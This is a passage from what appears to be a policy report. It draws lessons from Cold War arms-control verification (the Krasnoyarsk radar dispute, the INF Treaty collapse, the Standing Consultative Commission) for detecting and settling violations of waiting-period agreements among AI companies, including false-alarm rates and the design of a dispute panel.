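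Site visits have a similar problem. The IAEA's glossaries describe a state borrowing nuclear material from another facility to fill a gap while inspectors are present. A company with two days' notice could stop the forbidden work at a site and restart it after the inspectors left. If half of all cheats managed this every time, the inspectors' chance of catching a cheat would fall to 5% in a quarter and 17% in a year. Inspectors could raise the original yearly chance from 34% to 40% by never visiting the same site twice, but a company that noticed the pattern could move the work to a site they had already visited.

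### What false alarms cost

An evaluator who is quick to suspect a violation will also suspect honest companies. If an honest company has a 1% chance of setting off a false alarm each day, it has a 53% chance of setting off at least one during a 75-day waiting period. If companies break 10 out of 100 such waiting periods and the evaluator raises the alarm in 9 of those 10, it will also raise the alarm in about 48 of the 90 honest ones, so roughly five in six alarms will be false.

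If the IAEA's 5% limit applied to the whole 75 days, there would be only four or five false alarms, compared with nine real ones. The evaluator would have to keep the daily chance of a false alarm below 0.07%, which would mean requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm. This would probably delay some of the real alarms too.

Each false alarm takes up staff time and may needlessly open the company's code records to inspectors. At worst, a rival would break the agreement in the same way, in response to a violation that never happened. Waiting for certainty would avoid this mistake, but the rival might then respond too late to help. The parties therefore need a way to sort real alarms from false ones quickly.

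### The Standing Consultative Commission

Under the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement, American and Soviet officials raised and answered suspicions about compliance in the Standing Consultative Commission. It met in private and had no judge and no power to punish anyone. The officials also discussed accidental interference with satellites and agreed on procedures for dismantling weapons. Each government then decided for itself whether the other was complying. Later treaties set up similar commissions.

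This worked well for unclear rules. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) says that most early American complaints concerned ambiguities, which the two governments resolved through agreed statements. One statement covered what counted as testing a system "in ABM mode", because an air-defence missile might be tested secretly against ballistic missiles.

The Krasnoyarsk radar was a harder case. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. This one stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Soviet territory. American intelligence found it in July 1983, probably a year or more after construction had begun, according to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018). That was slower than expected for a building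 270 feet tall. But such radars took five to seven years to build, so the United States still had years to respond.

The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart that the radar violated the treaty, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The Soviet side replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, a use the treaty did not restrict, and that nobody could judge its purpose until it was running. It also accused the United States of building illegal radars in Greenland and Britain, a complaint that Podvig and Woolf think had some technical merit. Three members of Congress visited the Siberian site in 1987 and doubted that the radar would be very useful for tracking satellites. Soviet officials eventually conceded this point in the commission but did not admit that the radar violated the treaty.

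Washington's response was mild despite its firm statements. In March 1987 President Reagan called compliance with past agreements an essential prerequisite for new ones, yet he signed the INF Treaty nine months later. Koch and colleagues found no American response tailored to the radar. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that in August 1988 the United States declared that new nuclear agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood. It also considered declaring a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to abandon the ABM Treaty.

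Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar in September 1989. The next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station, which he compared in size to the Egyptian pyramids, had been an open violation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Dismantling began only around May 1990, according to an American source cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). Russia later asked to turn the remains into a furniture factory.

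Former Soviet officials have said that their government chose the Krasnoyarsk site because the legal alternative, near Norilsk, stood on permafrost and would have been expensive. They knew that building there would break the treaty but expected the United States to treat the violation as a technicality. Koch and colleagues conclude that the likelihood of detection did not deter the Soviet government, because it thought it could tolerate the American response.

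### Two later disputes

Whether a violation counted as significant was partly a political choice. Podvig and Woolf argue that the Krasnoyarsk radar could not have contributed meaningfully to a missile defence, though some Pentagon officials at the time disagreed. They contrast it with the RS-24, a missile Russia first tested in 2007. START I prohibited adding warheads to an existing type of missile, and the RS-24 was essentially an existing single-warhead missile with several warheads. The RS-24 allowed Russia to deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed. The United States chose not to object, and the treaty's commission agreed that Russia would attach a red box to the RS-24's container so that inspectors could distinguish it from the older missile.

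The INF Treaty had a worse outcome. In 2013 the United States told Russia that it suspected a banned cruise missile, and Russia denied having one. The treaty's commission first discussed the technical details in late 2016, and the United States first named the missile, the 9M729, in late 2017. The United States shared its evidence with some allies but never with Russia or the public. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so Russia could not have used them to clear itself. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

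Koch and colleagues credit the success over Krasnoyarsk largely to American persistence and the change of Soviet leadership. Podvig and Woolf put more weight on both governments wanting further treaties. The INF case supports Podvig and Woolf. The United States pressed its complaint for six years there too, but by the end neither government was willing to do much to save the treaty. The two cases also differed in that the governments agreed on what was standing near Krasnoyarsk but never agreed on which missile Russia had tested.

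### Scoring treaties by verification intensity

The INF Treaty's collapse also limits what companies can learn from the Alva Myrdal Centre's ranking, in which it came third of 31 agreements. Wan and colleagues built their score from six variables:

- the number of verification mechanisms;
- how deep inspectors' access goes;
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties;
- whether inspections start automatically or a party can delay or refuse them;
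- provisions on national technical means;
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover.

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access have the highest weights, at 2 each. Automatic inspections and coverage of a weapon's life have a weight of 1.5, and the other two variables have lower weights. Users of the online tool can adjust the weights and see how the ranking changes.

Wan and colleagues found that governments verify more dangerous weapons more strictly, by an average of about 14 points out of 100, but with large exceptions. The Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly over one another's territory, scored 36, above the average for high-risk weapons, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19. The researchers think politics at the time of the negotiations explains these exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does.

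The score measures what a treaty provides for, not whether it works. The Biological Weapons Convention, which gives nobody a right to inspect and which the Soviet Union violated on a huge scale, ranks slightly above the Antarctic Treaty, with 17. Yet the Antarctic Treaty lets its main members inspect any station at any time, and Antarctica has remained free of military bases. None of the variables measures how soon inspectors would detect a violation or what the other parties could do about it. An agreement that allowed a total of two visits a quarter across 20 sites could therefore earn a good score, even with a 10% chance of detecting a violation in time.

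### Who would settle disputes between companies?

AI companies have no equivalent of the Standing Consultative Commission. The regular meetings promised under the Accord are for discussing standards, not for answering one another's accusations.

A close copy of the commission would raise antitrust problems because competitors would be discussing their plans face to face. A neutral panel could hear each company separately and announce only its decision. The companies would have to choose its members before any dispute arose, since an accused company would otherwise have reason to contest the appointments. A government agency could do the same job with stronger powers, if it could act fast enough.

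Speed matters more than it did in the Cold War. About 25 waiting periods of 90 days would fit into the six years between the discovery of the radar and Gorbachev's letter. If an evaluator raised the alarm on day 23, and the company then had five days to reply and the panel took ten more to decide, the ruling would come on day 38. A company working 50% faster would by then be 19 days ahead, less than the 30-day lead the rivals had decided would matter.

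The panel could also order the company to cut off its research staff's access to the new model as soon as the panel received a credible alarm. At an honest company, this would interrupt the other work that staff may still do with the model during the waiting period. But it would do much less harm than a rival matching a violation that had not happened.

Much of the panel's work would probably concern definitions. *Verification*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that verification deters significant secret violations but not self-serving readings of ambiguous terms. In the waiting period, "help build" and "much stronger" are equally open to argument. If a researcher asks the new model to summarise a paper about training methods, one company might call that ordinary office work and another a violation. The panel would need to publish an answer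 before the first waiting period began, because the superpowers did so too late for some of their own disputes.
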